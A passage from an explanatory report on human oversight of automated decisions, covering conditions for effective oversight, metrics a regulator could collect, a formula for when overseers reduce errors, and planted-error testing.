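Despite this evidence, human oversight can work. The Allegheny staff caught mistaken scores, and The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* notes that human operators have also successfully intervened when autonomous cars got into danger. It concludes that the law should require organisations to test their oversight.

The fullest recent account of the conditions for success is by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they name three conditions for noticing a problem and two for acting on it. At a bank, these would be:

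- **Information is available.** The officer sees the applicant's documents and how certain the model is, as well as the score.
- **The officer can detect the warning signs.** An unusual case stands out on the screen and does not disappear among hundreds of routine alerts.
- **The officer interprets the signs correctly.** They know what counts as an error and later learn whether their past decisions were right.
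- **The officer is able to act.** They have the authority, the skill and the willingness to overrule the model.
- **Intervention is feasible.** Overruling the model takes minutes and does not cost the officer a bonus.

Each condition corresponds to a failure described above. Michigan's investigators had access to the files, but the agency's wage rule led to the wrong interpretation. The programmers did not look for the evidence that would have revealed the silent defects. The recruiters and lenders in the Commission's experiment were fully free to overrule the model but received no feedback on when they should.

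Gaube and colleagues also recommend oversight at several levels. For example, one person corrects individual outputs, another looks for trends and can have the model retrained, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. In Michigan, someone comparing thousands of cases might have noticed that the same wage calculation kept producing accusations.

The framework draws on decades of research into how people detect signals and supervise machines. Its authors developed it at a seminar in 2025 and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down each person's role showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Such exercises can expose gaps in a plan, but the authors did not measure whether overseers who met all five conditions caught more errors, so the framework as a whole has less evidence behind it than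 some of its parts do.

Having people record their own view before they see the software's is one of the better-supported oversight measures. Green cites experiments in which this improved the decisions people made with the software. It takes time, and early evidence suggests that users may dislike systems that make them think first. A bank could limit the step to applications near the cut-off, but it would then miss the model's errors in applications scored far from it.

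Green would require more than better design. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could go ahead. This puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system rather than the clerk who oversees it.

### What a regulator could measure

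A regulator needs measurements that an organisation cannot satisfy just by appointing an overseer. Mitchell and colleagues propose several, but each can mislead if used alone.

| Measure | Warning sign | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per review | Reviews stay short as cases become harder | An open file is not necessarily a read one |
| Override rate | Reviewers disagree less as a shift goes on | The later cases may be easier |
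| Requests for more evidence | Reviewers ask for nothing extra when more is at stake | They may request documents and ignore them |
| Planted errors | Reviewers approve known mistakes | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Later audit of past decisions | Auditors disagree with decisions that reviewers approved | Auditors may share the reviewers' mistaken method |

The easiest measure of oversight to collect is the override rate, the share of the model's decisions that officers overturn. It is also the hardest to interpret, because a low rate can mean either that officers defer to the model or that the model is accurate. Requiring a minimum rate would do more harm than good, because officers could meet it by overturning correct decisions. The regulator therefore needs to know which decisions officers overturn.

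Let *p* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *H* the share of wrong decisions that the overseer corrects, and *F* the share of correct decisions that the overseer wrongly overturns. The overseer reduces the total number of errors only if

*H* × *p* > *F* × (1 − *p*).

As systems become more accurate, overseers must be much more careful to do any good. If a model is wrong in 2% of cases and an officer corrects 70% of those errors, the officer must wrongly overturn fewer than about 1.4% of the correct decisions to reduce the total number of errors. In Michigan, where reviewers reversed 85% of the computer's own findings, cancelling every finding without reading it would have reduced the errors from 85 in every hundred to 15.

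This assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If wrongly refusing a benefit does ten times as much harm as wrongly granting one, and the system's errors are all wrongful refusals, the overseer could overturn up to about 14% of the correct refusals and still do more good than harm. The regulator or the legislature has to decide how much worse one error is than the other, because experiments can't determine this.

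Planted errors measure *H*, and planted correct cases measure *F*. The organisation mixes both into ordinary work and removes them before they affect anyone. Using more planted errors gives a more precise estimate. If officers catch 35 of 50, the result is 70%, but their true rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 83%. If they catch 350 of 500, the range narrows to between 66% and 74%. The test should include silent errors like those in the coding experiment, and cases where the agency's usual method gives the wrong answer. Such tests would also help Colorado enforce its rule that a reviewer must not default to the system's output.

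Regulators could also ask how much human review a system needs to be reliable enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. For 10,000 cases, that is a difference of 960 reviews, which a bank would want to know before choosing a supplier or deciding how many officers to employ.

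All these measurements involve watching employees. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data to judge staff performance, and that people may work towards the measure instead of the goal it represents. An officer who fears being dismissed for missing a test error may reject every doubtful file. A regulator could reduce this risk by asking for results by team and by requiring the organisation to respond first with smaller caseloads, breaks or better information. If the overseers still miss too many errors, the organisation should have to change the system or stop using it.
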